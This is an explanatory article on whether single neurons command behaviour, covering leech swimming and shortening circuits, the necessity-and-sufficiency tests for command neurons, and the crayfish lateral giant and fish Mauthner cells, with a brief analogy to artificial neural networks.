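# Can a decision be traced to one neuron? Command neurons, distributed circuits and the leech experiments

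## Background: how a small nervous system turns a touch into a behaviour

In some animals, an experimenter can set off a whole behaviour, such as an escape or a bout of swimming, by stimulating a single nerve cell. Neuroscientists call the cell a command neuron if its activity is both sufficient and necessary to start that behaviour. The cell may be where the nervous system selects that behaviour over others, as the name suggests, or it may only carry out the result of a process spread across many cells. The medicinal leech is well suited to telling these possibilities apart because it has few neurons, researchers can find the same ones from one leech to the next, and the same stimulus sometimes makes it swim and sometimes makes it crawl.

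### Neurons and rhythms

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside negative at rest (around −50 millivolts in leech neurons). Depolarising the cell moves that voltage towards zero. If the voltage passes a threshold, most neurons fire a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along the cell's fibres to its synapses, the contacts through which it affects other cells. Hyperpolarising the cell makes the voltage more negative, so a spike becomes less likely. Neurons constantly do both to each other through excitatory and inhibitory synapses. An experimenter can do the same by passing current through a fine electrode inserted into the cell.

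Sensory neurons respond to events such as pressure on the skin. Motor neurons act on muscles, and in the leech some make a muscle contract while others make it relax. Interneurons are the cells in between. The leech's local bend, in which the body curves away from a touch, uses all three. Pressure-sensitive neurons called P cells excite some interneurons and inhibit others, and these interneurons connect to the motor neurons (Tomina and Wagenaar, 2017, *A double-sided microscope to realize whole-ganglion imaging of membrane potential*). Muscle on the touched side shortens while muscle on the far side relaxes. The response is precise enough that touches only one millimetre apart produce different patterns of muscle activity, according to *Higher Network Activity Induced by Tactile Compared to Electrical Stimulation*.

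Swimming, unlike a bend, is a repeated movement. The repetition comes from a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm without needing rhythmic input. *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches* (Lamb and Calabrese, 2011) sorts the neurons of the leech's swimming circuit into three groups that fire a third of a cycle apart. This pattern can be modelled as a ring in which group A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A. While A fires, B is silent and cannot inhibit C. C then starts to fire and silences A, which frees B. B in turn silences C, which frees A, and the cycle begins again. The real circuit is more complicated and also uses excitation, but the model explains how cells that would not produce a rhythm alone can produce one together. It does not explain what starts the swimming.

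### The medicinal leech

Medicinal leeches (genus *Hirudo*) are segmented worms that live in and around fresh water and feed on blood. Their nervous system is a cord running along the belly, with a head brain at one end, a tail brain at the other and 21 nearly identical ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, between them. Each ganglion has about 400 neurons, so the 21 together have roughly 8,400. Most neurons come in left-right pairs. The cell bodies are large, at 15 to 70 micrometres across, and form a layer on the surface of the ganglion, where an electrode can reach them.

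The layout of that shell varies so little that researchers can match a neuron in one ganglion with its counterpart in the next ganglion or in another leech, as *A classic model animal in the 21st century* explains. This is why leech neurons have names. DE-3, for instance, is a motor neuron that excites the muscles running lengthwise along the back. Experimenters need these names to be sure they are stimulating the same cell in different animals.

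Not every cell can be matched to the map. When Tomina and Wagenaar imaged both faces of a ganglion in eight experiments, they could assign an average of 242 of the roughly 400 cells to known positions. Cells in matching positions can also differ in their connections. In the circuit that drives the leech's heartbeat, the strengths of corresponding synapses differ up to fivefold between animals, although the circuit produces a heartbeat in all of them. A result from one named cell in one leech is therefore good evidence about that cell in other leeches, though the size of its effect may differ.

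Most of the circuitry for movement is in the ganglia of the nerve cord. In *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron*, Ashaber, Tomina and colleagues (2021) treat one ganglion as a stand-in for a whole nervous system, because it contains the full path from sensation through self-generated rhythm to motor output. However, some of the neurons that can trigger swimming or crawling are in the head brain.

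### Swimming, crawling and shortening

To swim, a leech releases both suckers, flattens its body into a ribbon and sends waves along it from front to back. Muscles along the back and belly contract in turn, and a full cycle takes between 0.3 and 1 second. To crawl, the leech anchors its rear sucker, stretches forward by contracting the circular muscles around its body, plants the front sucker, releases the rear one and pulls its rear end forward with the lengthwise muscles. Each step takes 3 to 10 seconds and carries the animal about two-thirds to three-quarters of its own length.

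Whole-body shortening has no rhythm. The lengthwise muscles on both sides contract at once, and the front end jerks back from whatever touched it. Migliori, Palmer and Kristan (2012), in *Signal analysis of whole-body shortening behavior in Hirudo verbana*, found that the contraction usually starts near the stimulated point and spreads at a fixed, very high speed. The researchers also cut the nerve containing the S cells, a chain of fast-conducting neurons that was an obvious candidate for carrying the signal. The signal arrived a little late beyond the cut and then travelled on at its old speed, so other pathways evidently carried it across the gap.

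The behaviour a touch produces depends mostly on where it lands. The experiments in *Multiplexed modulation of behavioral choice* mapped this by electrically stimulating 24 leeches at points along the body. On a moist surface with no standing water, stimulation near the front mostly caused shortening, stimulation in the middle caused local bending, and stimulation at the rear caused crawling. These regions overlapped, and in some stretches of the body two behaviours were about equally likely.

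No leech swam on the moist surface. In water, leeches did swim, mainly after stimulation towards the rear. In water half as deep as the leech was thick, rear stimulation still produced more crawling than swimming. When the depth was four times the leech's thickness, that difference disappeared, so the same stimulus in the same place could lead to either behaviour. After drinking their fill of blood, seven leeches crawled more and swam less, and took about three weeks to return to their earlier behaviour.

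Leeches sometimes combined swimming and crawling. In shallow water, 5 to 15 per cent of responses were hybrids, in which the leech made swimming waves with its rear sucker still attached and then finished the movement as a crawling step. In deeper water, less than one per cent of responses were hybrids. A theory of how the nervous system chooses between swimming and crawling has to allow for these mixtures.

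### Behaviour without a body

Electrodes are hard to keep in place in a moving animal, so leech researchers remove the nerve cord and keep it alive in a dish. The isolated cord can still produce the motor nerve signals for most leech behaviours, even though it has no muscles to move. This activity is called fictive behaviour.

Each behaviour has its own pattern of motor neuron activity. In fictive swimming, the motor neurons for the back and the belly fire alternately. In fictive crawling, they fire together and alternate with the motor neurons of the circular muscles. Lamb and Calabrese reproduce a recording in which an isolated cord switches from fictive crawling to fictive swimming. Activity in the back and belly neurons rises and falls together about every 20 seconds, then abruptly starts alternating about once a second. Fictive shortening appears as a rapid burst in the back and belly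 motor neurons on both sides at once.

Experimenters can start these patterns in several ways. Tomina and Wagenaar evoked swimming by electrically stimulating a nerve towards the rear of the cord, and crawling by stimulating nerve roots of the tail brain. Even a single ganglion can produce the crawling rhythm. Radice, Sanchez Merlinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-specific premotor inhibition modulates leech rhythmic motor output*, bathed isolated ganglia in dopamine, a signalling chemical, and recorded the rhythm from their nerves. They also filmed intact leeches with dots painted along their backs, and found that the order of events within a cycle was much the same in the isolated ganglion as in the moving animal.

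An isolated cord reproduces the pattern better than its speed. It can take 20 seconds over a crawling cycle, at least twice as long as an intact leech, and its swimming rhythm is slower too, because it lacks the feedback that stretched muscles normally supply. Leeches also seem to sense water depth through receptors in the head, since cutting the nerves to the head makes them swim more in both deep and shallow water. An isolated cord has no such receptors, so it can still produce swimming on one trial and crawling on the next, but without one of the main cues that would influence the choice in a pond.

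### Choosing a behaviour and setting one off

*Decision Points* (Gaudry and Kristan, 2012) defines "choice" and "decision-making" in a way that does not require deliberation, so both terms can apply to a leech. An animal makes a choice when it could respond to more than one stimulus or behavioural state and responds to just one. The choice is the motor pattern that follows, or the absence of one, and decision-making is the neural process that leads to it. An experimenter can observe a choice by watching the animal, but has to look inside the nervous system to observe decision-making.

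A second distinction, between triggering a behaviour and selecting it, matters even more for command neurons. Triggering means starting the behaviour, while selecting means choosing it when others were possible. One cell could do both, but an experiment on feeding leeches shows how separate the two processes can be.

A leech that has begun a blood meal ignores touches that would normally make it shorten, swim or crawl. Gaudry and Kristan traced this to the first synapses on the path. During feeding the P cells still respond to a touch, but the signal they pass on is weaker, in some cases by more than half. The researchers then bypassed those synapses by injecting current into cell 204, an interneuron two synapses further along that can start swimming. They did this while the front of a partly dissected leech was feeding, and the rear of the animal swam. So cell 204 could trigger swimming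 even while the leech's nervous system had, in effect, selected feeding, and that selection had taken place upstream of the cell. Stimulating cell 204 and watching the leech swim would not have been enough to show this.

Stimuli can also conflict. Kristan reported in *How the leech nervous system chooses among behaviors* that a leech normally swims when touched at the rear and shortens when touched at the front, but always shortens when touched at both ends together. A touch at the front makes it shorten even if it is already swimming. The nervous system must resolve the conflict, but the behaviour alone does not show whether a few specialised cells or a large group do this.

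### Two pictures of a decision

In a 2008 review, *Neuronal decision-making circuits*, William Kristan described two ways this might work. Kristan is a neurobiologist at the University of California San Diego and a co-author of many of the leech studies.

In the first, each behaviour has its own decision cells, and the cells for different behaviours inhibit one another. Suppose a touch excites both the swim cells and the crawl cells, but the swim cells slightly more. The swim cells then inhibit the crawl cells more strongly than the crawl cells inhibit them. As the crawl cells become less active, the swim cells receive less inhibition and become more active, until they suppress the crawl cells completely. In this arrangement, it makes sense to ask which cells produced the decision to swim.

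In the second picture, the same cells take part in several behaviours, each with a different pattern of activity across them. The state of the network is like a ball on a landscape with several hollows. The connections between the cells shape the landscape, and incoming signals help to determine where the ball starts and which way it rolls. Each hollow is an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. One hollow corresponds to swimming and another to crawling. No cell represents either behaviour, but changing one cell's activity might still tip the ball into a different hollow if the ball were near a ridge.

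The two accounts overlap, because two groups of cells that inhibit each other strongly enough also form a network with two attractors. They differ in whether the deciding cells are dedicated to one behaviour or shared. If a behaviour depends on dedicated cells, silencing them should eliminate it, whereas silencing a few shared cells should change the probability of a behaviour, perhaps of several at once.

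Both pictures have some support. Pirger, Crossley and colleagues (2014), in *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice*, found evidence for the first in pond snails, where withdrawal and feeding have separate circuits and a touch that makes the snail withdraw also inhibits feeding. Esch and Kristan (2002), in *Decision-Making in the Leech Nervous System*, argued for something closer to the second in the leech. They found that most neurons, including ones high in the decision process, are active in more than one behaviour, and proposed that the combination of active decision neurons determines what the animal does.

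Tomina and Wagenaar later measured the overlap within one ganglion. About 10 per cent of the cells took part in local bending, swimming and crawling, 33 per cent in two of the three and 42 per cent in only one. The shared cells are weak evidence for the second picture, because a cell can be shared if it contributes to the decision or if it contributes to the movement that follows. DE-3, for example, is active in all three behaviours because all three use the muscle it controls. Researchers cannot distinguish these two roles from recordings made once the behaviour is under way. They need to record the cells before the movement starts, on trials where one stimulus can lead to either outcome.

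### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks pose a similar problem. Their basic element is the unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, runs them through its layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply that refuses a request therefore appears one token at a time, though the activations may have made a refusal likely before the first word. Units have no membrane voltage and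 most of these networks have no spikes, so they resemble neurons only loosely. But anyone with access to the network can read every activation and change any of them, which no experimenter can yet do with all the neurons of a leech.

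## What counts as a command neuron: the tests of necessity and sufficiency

The small paired limbs under a crayfish's abdomen, called swimmerets, beat in a steady rhythm. Wiersma and Ikeda (1964), in *Interneurons commanding swimmeret movements in the crayfish*, introduced the term "command neuron" for cells that control this beating. According to *Acute Genetic Manipulation of Neuronal Activity*, Ikeda recorded the bursts of motor activity that accompany the strokes in Wiersma's laboratory at Caltech. He teased apart the fibres running between ganglia and stimulated them one after another until he found a few that turned the bursts on or off. Because his electrodes stimulated very thin bundles of fibres, he could only infer that one cell in each bundle produced the effect.

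According to *Neural control of interappendage phase during locomotion*, the command neurons set the general level of excitation, oscillator neurons in each half of a ganglion produce the alternating strokes, and coordinating neurons keep the segments in step. The command neurons therefore switch on a set of central pattern generators but do not make the rhythm themselves.

Wiersma and Ikeda coined the term in their 1964 paper on swimmerets, although many later accounts say they coined it for the tail flip with which a crayfish escapes. Atwood and Wiersma (1967), in *Command Interneurons in the Crayfish Central Nervous System*, treated the two behaviours separately. Wiersma had shown years before the 1964 paper that a single spike in one giant nerve fibre sets off a tail flip, whereas the swimmeret fibres cause beating when an experimenter stimulates them repeatedly. From the start, "command"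 covered both triggering a movement and keeping one going.

### Kupfermann and Weiss's definition

By the late 1970s neuroscientists were applying the term "command neuron" to many kinds of cells. Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss, two neurobiologists at Columbia University, later explained in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990) why this had annoyed them. They had been studying the metacerebral cell, a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that releases the signalling chemical serotonin. Stimulating this cell never produced a behaviour and only altered activity that other neurons had already started, although its very large number of output connections and its fibres to muscles made it look like an ideal command neuron. Other researchers reported that the corresponding cell in related animals could evoke behaviour, and some began calling all of these cells command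 neurons.

Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, complained that the word implied an important role in normal behaviour, while most researchers used it for any neuron that evoked some response when an experimenter stimulated it. They proposed that a command neuron should be "both necessary and sufficient for the initiation of a given behavior", and set out three tests:

1. Record the neuron while the animal receives a stimulus and performs a well-specified behaviour, to find out how the cell normally fires.
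2. Remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour. If so, the neuron is necessary.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour follows. If so, the neuron is sufficient.

The stimulation test depends on a recording of the cell's normal activity, because an experimenter can make a cell fire far faster than it ever does naturally. A behaviour that appears only at those rates is weak evidence of what the cell normally does.

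Kupfermann and Weiss also used the term "command system" for a group of neurons that pass the tests together but not individually. A member that produces part of the behaviour when fired alone is a "command element". One that produces nothing alone, but changes what the others produce, is a "modulatory element", which is roughly what the *Aplysia* cell had turned out to be.

The journal printed the article with commentaries, several of them openly doubtful. Graham Hoyle's was titled "Who believes in 'command neurons'?", and William Chapple's was "Do we need 'command' neurons?". John Fentress discussed whether such neurons are sufficient, and Sten Grillner suggested a "central program controlling system" as the alternative. When the journal returned to the subject in 1986, Janis Weeks called the concept "good in theory, difficult to justify in practice". Rhanor Gillette's commentary was titled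 "Command neurons? Fap!". Kien (1986), in *From command fibers to command systems to consensus*, questioned whether the labels were still useful.

In their 1990 retrospect, Kupfermann and Weiss recalled that people had mostly argued about whether such a narrow definition was worth having. Some colleagues at their departmental seminar had thought that defining the term better was a waste of time. Kupfermann and Weiss accepted that their definition had problems, and thought that researchers cited the paper mainly for its method. That seems fair, since the tests have lasted better than the category. The name is still in use, though. Fernandez-Acosta, Zanini and colleagues (2025) applied it to a single fruit fly neuron in *Triggering and modulation of a complex behavior*.

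### When several cells share the job

The definition works well when one cell alone controls a behaviour. It gives stranger results when cells can substitute for one another, as a few hypothetical circuits show.

Suppose a behaviour starts whenever either of two cells fires, and the usual stimulus fires both. Stimulating either cell produces the behaviour, so each is sufficient. If one is removed, the other still starts the behaviour, so neither is necessary. Neither counts as a command neuron, even though no other cell can start the behaviour. An experimenter who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither was involved.

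Now suppose both cells have to fire. Each is necessary, because removing either one abolishes the behaviour, but neither is sufficient, because stimulating one alone does nothing. Again, neither cell is a command neuron, but this time the stimulation experiment would lead a researcher to dismiss them both.

Suppose a larger group has five cells, any three of which are enough to start the behaviour. No single cell is sufficient, because two others must fire with it. If one dies, the remaining four can still start the behaviour, so no cell is necessary either. Every cell would therefore count as irrelevant by both tests, even though the cells start the behaviour together.

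But if two of the cells are already firing, a third is both sufficient, because it brings the total to three, and necessary, because without it the total stays at two. The cell now passes both tests it failed before, although its connections are the same and only its neighbours' activity has changed.

The other four cells can be on or off in 16 combinations, and the fifth cell makes a difference only in the 6 where exactly two are on. With fewer than two on, the behaviour fails whatever the fifth cell does, and with three or four on, it happens anyway. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the behaviour occurs in 5 of them (31 per cent) when the fifth cell is silent and in 11 (69 per cent) when it fires. An experimenter who stimulated this cell on many trials would see a large effect and might reasonably think the cell was special, even though stimulating any of the other four would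 have given the same result.

The idea of a command system does not fully solve this problem. Any three of the five cells are sufficient as a group, and they are also necessary as a group, since removing them leaves only two, which is too few. The circuit therefore contains ten overlapping trios that pass both tests, as does the full set of five. If a researcher found one trio and called it *the* command system, that choice would depend only on the order in which the experiments were done.

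*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Several studies had argued that animals could retrieve memories without it. A researcher relying on those studies might never have tried stimulating it, and so would have missed that its activity can be sufficient for retrieval. A finding that an area is "not necessary" shows only that the animal managed without it under one set of conditions, and the area may still contribute when it is present.

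### The argument over the words

Biologists use the phrase "necessary and sufficient" in some 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (Nature, 2018). The article covered a complaint by Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara, who argued in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* (2018) that most of this usage is wrong.

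In logic, a condition is sufficient if the result follows whenever the condition holds. The gene *eyeless* is necessary but not strictly sufficient for the development of a retina, although geneticists often describe it as both. A retina doesn't develop everywhere the gene exists, because other genes and factors have to be present too. Similarly, no neuron is strictly sufficient for swimming, since the animal also needs a working pattern generator, motor neurons and muscles.

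The Yoshiharas proposed replacing "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", and described the hunt for command neurons as a witch hunt. *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) reports that they counted only three cells that met the true criteria, one each in a lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019) replied in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* that geneticists never used the phrase in the logician's sense. They consider it shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment, in which researchers removed something and the effect disappeared, then activated it and the effect appeared.

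Anderson and Sternberg are right that the shorthand is harmless among people who remember what it stands for. It becomes misleading when people leave out the conditions. "Stimulating this cell made a resting leech swim in deep water" becomes "this cell is sufficient for swimming", and then "this cell decides when the leech swims". The Yoshiharas' new terms would not prevent that last step. "Inducing" is a weaker claim than "sufficient", but a neuron that induces a behavior could still be far from where the nervous system makes the choice.

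*Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* uses the term "fallacy of the converse" for concluding that a circuit controls aggression because manipulating the circuit changed aggression. Manipulating a circuit that controls aggression should change aggression, but such a change doesn't prove that the circuit controls it.

### Why a relay can pass every test

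Imagine that a network of a hundred cells determines whether an animal swims or crawls. When the outcome is swimming, the network excites a single cell, R, which switches on the central pattern generator for swimming. R has no other inputs and sends nothing back to the network.

Neuron R fires before each bout of swimming. The animal cannot swim without R, and it swims when an experimenter fires R in its normal pattern. R therefore meets Kupfermann and Weiss's definition of a command neuron, but it only relays a result reached elsewhere and has no influence over whether the network settles on swimming or crawling.

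Hoy (1986) titled his commentary *Do K & W criteria define only command neurons?*, and a good reason to answer no is that relay neurons could also meet the criteria. Even a motor neuron could meet them if the behaviour were a twitch of one muscle that no other neuron supplied. Cell 204 shows that this problem arises in practice, because it could still trigger swimming in a feeding leech.

The tests miss this because they compare swimming with not swimming, rather than with another behavior the animal could have chosen. A better experiment would silence R on trials when the animal was about to swim and record what it did instead. If the animal did nothing, R was probably carrying out a choice the network had already made. If it crawled, R was probably taking part in the competition between behaviors, perhaps by inhibiting the cells for crawling.

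Even this would not be conclusive, because real circuits are rarely as one-directional as the imaginary one. Kupfermann and Weiss cited a report of command neurons that receive signals back from the motor network they excite. Silencing such a cell could disturb the network above it as well as the movement below. The phrase "a given behaviour" is also a problem, because some cells can start more than one. The leech neuron R3b-1, for example, can start either swimming or crawling.

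An output cell can also combine the signals for and against an action rather than just relay a decision made elsewhere, and the best-known command neuron seems to do this.

### The crayfish lateral giant neuron

Two pairs of giant fibres, one lateral and one medial, run the length of the crayfish nerve cord. Near the brain of an adult they are 100 to 200 micrometres across, wide enough to see under a light microscope. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (2022) describes how Wiersma took advantage of their size in 1938. He partly dissected the animal, separated each giant fibre from the tissue around it and gave it a single electrical stimulus. The tail flexed only when the stimulus exceeded a certain strength.

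In 1972 Jeff Wine and Frank Krasne put recording electrodes into freely moving crayfish, then tapped, pinched and touched the animals. A sharp tap on the abdomen fired the lateral giant fibres and pitched the crayfish upwards and forwards. A tap near the head fired the medial giant fibres and sent it straight backwards. Both responses began after about 4 milliseconds. More gradual stimuli produced a third kind of tail flip, which did not involve the giant fibres, took around 200 milliseconds to begin and varied in direction.

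The speed of tail flips driven by giant fibres helps crayfish escape predators. When dragonfly nymphs attacked young crayfish, these tail flips succeeded 44 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the slower kind.

In 1981 Olson and Krasne tested necessity by passing hyperpolarising current into the lateral giant so that it could not spike, then applying a stimulus that would normally have caused a tail flip. The motor response did not appear. Together with Wiersma's stimulation experiments, this result makes the lateral giant one of the few neurons with a strong case for being both necessary and sufficient.

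The claim needs qualifying, because the lateral giant is strictly a chain of neurons, one per segment. They are joined end to end by electrical synapses so strong that a spike runs through the chain as if it were a single fibre. The chains on the two sides are also coupled. When Wiersma stimulated one lateral giant near the brain, he recorded two lateral giant spikes further down the cord.

The behaviour also has to be defined narrowly. The lateral giant is necessary for the fast flip that follows a sudden touch to the rear, but a crayfish without it could still escape by the slower route. Stimulating the neuron directly produces the flip without the swimming that usually follows, so it is sufficient only for the first movement of an escape.

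The evidence suggests that the lateral giant helps make the choice rather than only relaying it. Touch-sensitive hairs on the tail excite it both directly and through interneurons, and it responds best when these signals arrive together, as they do in a sudden attack. Signals from the front of the body can also bring it closer to threshold. When a crayfish is feeding, or is being held so that a flip would be useless, neurons further forward inhibit the lateral giant, and an ordinary tap no longer fires it. This inhibition acts on the lateral giant itself, not on the sensory or motor parts of the circuit. Excitation and inhibition therefore combine in this cell, and whether the crayfish makes a fast escape depends on whether the cell's voltage crosses the threshold.

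The slower tail flips use the same abdomen, but a large pool of interneurons drives them. Each interneuron has its own connections, and the mix of active cells appears to set the form of the movement. The same animal thus has a dedicated trigger for a fast, fixed escape and a distributed system for a slower one that it can steer, so a finding about one behaviour doesn't show how the nervous system controls another.

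### The Mauthner cell

Fish have a comparable pair of neurons, the Mauthner cells, one on each side of the hindbrain. Each cell sends its fibre, or axon, across the midline and down the spinal cord. A single spike in the left cell makes the muscles along the right side contract almost at once, which bends the fish into a C shape and turns it to the right. The fish then straightens and swims off fast.

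The Mauthner cell was the obvious vertebrate candidate for a command neuron until researchers removed it. Eaton, Lavender and Wieland (1982) destroyed it in goldfish, and the fish still made fast starts. They explained this in their title, *Alternative neural pathways initiate fast-start responses*. Zottoli, Newman and colleagues (1999), in *Decrease in occurrence of fast startle responses after selective Mauthner cell ablation*, found that goldfish without either Mauthner cell startled significantly less often but still startled. For decades this looked like the case of two sufficient cells, in which removing one only shows that the other is also sufficient.

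Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain*, found a problem with earlier removal experiments, in which researchers had checked that the cell body was gone, but not the axon. Hecker and colleagues destroyed Mauthner cells in zebrafish larvae with a laser, then watched the axons under a microscope while testing the same fish's escapes. The axon outlived the cell body for a surprisingly long time and still worked. The larvae could make rapid escapes, though much less often, as long as the first stretch of the axon, where spikes begin, was intact. Once that stretch had decayed, the rapid escapes disappeared completely.

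The goldfish experiments had found much the same pattern, with fish startling less often but sometimes just as fast. The new work was on zebrafish, so it does not prove that surviving axons explain the older results, but they are now the most likely explanation.

In five larvae the researchers removed only one of the two Mauthner cells, so each fish served as its own control. Escapes that could use the remaining cell were as fast as those of untreated larvae, but escapes in the other direction were slower and rarer. The deficit was still there when the researchers retested 13 adult fish about five months after removing one cell. They also put larvae lacking both cells in tanks with untreated larvae and a hungry damselfly nymph, and over seven hours the nymphs caught more of the larvae without Mauthner cells. Destroying two neurons elsewhere in the brain made no such difference.

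The Mauthner cell is necessary only for the fastest escapes, because fish without it still make slower turns, which other cells can produce. *C Starts with Mauthner Cells and Without* describes work by Kohashi and Oda showing that similar, smaller neurons nearby can trigger escapes on their own. In *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* (2021), four goldfish recovered some startle responses after losing both Mauthner cells and then having their spinal cords crushed. The crush would have severed any surviving Mauthner axon, so other neurons probably produced these responses.

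The Mauthner cell arguably fails the sufficiency test as Kupfermann and Weiss worded it, because they require the complete response. Stimulating the cell produces a C-shaped turn, but usually a weaker one than a real stimulus causes. Kohashi and Oda found that the escape is stronger when one of the smaller neurons also fires.

The direction of the turn also depends on inhibitory neurons, which connect to the two Mauthner cells in a circuit that helps the fish turn away from a sound (Renninger and Orger, 2016, *A choice motif*).

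Archerfish give the clearest reason to think that much of the processing happens upstream of the Mauthner cell. These fish shoot insects off branches with a jet of water and then race other fish to the spot where the prey will land. Schuster (2023), in *The archerfish predictive C-start*, reports that they can begin turning toward that spot as little as 40 milliseconds after the insect starts to fall. They judge its height, speed and direction, turn to within about 6 degrees of the landing point, and leave at the speed needed to arrive when the insect does. The movement is indistinguishable from an escape, and Schuster thinks the simplest explanation is that a Mauthner cell gives the final signal to move in both cases.

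If so, the cell fires one spike whether the fish is fleeing or hunting, and whether the turn is large or small. A single spike in one of the two cells can determine when the fish turns and in which direction, but other neurons must set the angle and speed.

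## Stimulating and silencing single neurons in the leech

Neuroscientists understand the leech's swimming circuit better than its circuits for crawling or shortening, and they traced much of it one neuron at a time. After identifying the sensory cells in the 1960s, they worked backwards from the muscles to the motor neurons, then to the pattern generator, then to the cells that switch it on. A much older experiment had shown that a leech can still swim with its head brain and tail brain disconnected from the nerve cord. They therefore knew to look in the ganglia in between, which can produce the rhythm without either brain.

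### From the skin to the muscles

The swimming circuit has five levels:

| Level | Main cells | Where the cell bodies lie | Part in swimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | T, P and N cells | Every ganglion | Respond to a touch |
| Trigger | Tr1, SE1 | Head brain | Start a bout |
| Gating | 204, 205 | Ganglia 9 to 16 | Start a bout and keep it going |
| Pattern generator | 28, 115, 208 and others | Ganglia along the cord | Produce the rhythm |
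| Motor | DE-3 and others | Every ganglion | Contract or relax the muscles |

T cells respond to a light touch, P cells to pressure that dents the skin, and N cells to stimuli strong enough to do damage. The P and N cells at the front of the leech directly excite Tr1, a pair of neurons whose fibres run the length of the nerve cord. Tr1 directly excites the gating cells. If an experimenter makes one Tr1 cell fire 30 to 50 times a second for about a second, the cord can start producing the swimming rhythm. Researchers call Tr1 a trigger cell because stimulating it harder does not make the swimming bout last longer, and it is silent once swimming is under way.

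The SE1 cells, another pair in the head brain, are harder to assign to one level. Brodfuehrer, Parker and colleagues found in *Regulation of the Segmental Swim Generating System* that SE1 directly excites every cell 204 they examined and three cells of the pattern generator. It also strongly excites the motor neurons for the back muscles. A brief burst in SE1 can start swimming, usually within a second. During a swimming bout, a brief burst shifts the timing of the rhythm and a longer one slows it down.

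Brodfuehrer and colleagues also silenced SE1. In most cords that were not swimming, hyperpolarising just one of the two SE1 cells removed all the excitatory input to cell 204. They suggested that SE1 works as a gain control, setting how easily a touch can start swimming. The result fits that suggestion, but because it comes from resting cords, it shows only what keeps cell 204 partly excited between bouts. It does not show whether a strong touch could still start swimming through Tr1 with SE1 silent.

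Other cells in the head brain inhibit swimming. SIN1 normally fires steadily while the leech is at rest, then falls silent 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the first swimming cycle. Depolarising it during a swimming bout usually ends the bout. Silencing it does not start one, however, so something else must also excite the swimming circuit. SIN1 is probably a minor member of a larger group of inhibitory cells, most of them unidentified.

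### Cell 204

Janis Weeks, one of the sceptics about command neurons in 1986, had earlier found one of the best candidates for a command neuron, cell 204. Weeks and Kristan (1978) described it in *Initiation, maintenance and modulation of swimming in the medicinal leech by the activity of a single neurone*. When they made one cell 204 fire about 20 to 50 times a second in an isolated nerve cord, the cord began producing the motor pattern for swimming. The pattern generally continued for as long as they kept the cell firing fast enough.

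Cell 204's behavior in normal swimming makes this more convincing. It fires at a high rate throughout a bout, so the experimenters were not forcing it into a wholly unnatural state. It also connects directly to cells 28, 115 and 208 of the pattern generator, and in later experiments the cord swam faster when cell 204 fired faster. One neuron among more than 8,000 can therefore start swimming, sustain it and change its speed.

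It is harder to say whether cell 204 is necessary, because the leech has seven of them, one in each ganglion from the tenth to the sixteenth, and a close counterpart, cell 205, in the ninth. Hyperpolarising one of these eight cells leaves seven that could have the same effect. *The brain matters* (Mullins and Friesen, 2012) describes the eight together as essential for swimming, but later says only that cell 204 is "likely essential" for maintaining it. A direct test of the whole group would require silencing all eight at once. Until that is done, a single cell 204 counts as a command-like neuron and the eight together as a plausible command system.

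The feeding experiment had shown that cell 204 can trigger swimming when the rest of the nervous system has selected another behavior. Shortening raises a different question, because a touch that makes the leech shorten must stop the swimming circuit from acting on the same muscles.

### What happens to the swimming cells when a leech shortens

If the leech chooses through competition between command neurons, as in the first of Kristan's two pictures, a touch at the front should excite the cells that command shortening, and these should inhibit the cells that command swimming. The inhibition would most simply act on the trigger cells at the top of the swimming circuit, because if they were silenced, nothing further down would need to change.

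Shaw and Kristan (1997) tested this in *The neuronal basis of the behavioral choice between swimming and shortening in the leech*. They used partly dissected leeches so that they could record from single neurons while the animal responded. They gave stimuli that produced shortening and recorded how neurons at each level of the swimming circuit reacted.

The stimulus excited most of the command-like swimming neurons, including every one tested at the top level. It inhibited a smaller set of cells, all at lower levels, including cell 204 and one member of the pattern generator. Lamb and Calabrese name Tr1 and SE1 among the excited cells. Both can start swimming when an experimenter stimulates them, yet they are also active during a behaviour that makes swimming impossible.

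Tr1 receives direct sensory input from P and N cells at the leech's front end, where a touch makes the animal shorten. A touch there should excite Tr1 whatever the leech does next, but it also inhibits cell 204, so Tr1's activity does not lead to swimming. When an experimenter stimulates Tr1 alone, that inhibition is missing and the nerve cord produces the swimming pattern. Tr1 is therefore sufficient for swimming only when cell 204 is not inhibited.

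This result is a serious problem for the idea that command neurons compete at the top of the circuit. If they did, the swimming cells at that level should have been inhibited when the leech shortened instead of swimming. Competition could still occur lower down, where inhibition reaches cell 204 and the pattern generator. The behaviours would then exclude each other at a level closer to the muscles than the cells that researchers had regarded as the highest in command.

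Alternatively, the top cells may help determine the behaviour in combination. Activity in Tr1 and SE1 alone might favour swimming, while activity in those two cells plus several others might favour shortening. Esch and Kristan proposed such a scheme in their 2002 review. Shaw and Kristan's recordings are compatible with it but do not show that Tr1 and SE1 contribute to shortening, because the two cells could simply be responding to the touch. Silencing them while touching the front of the leech would help settle this, since shortening should change if they contribute to it.

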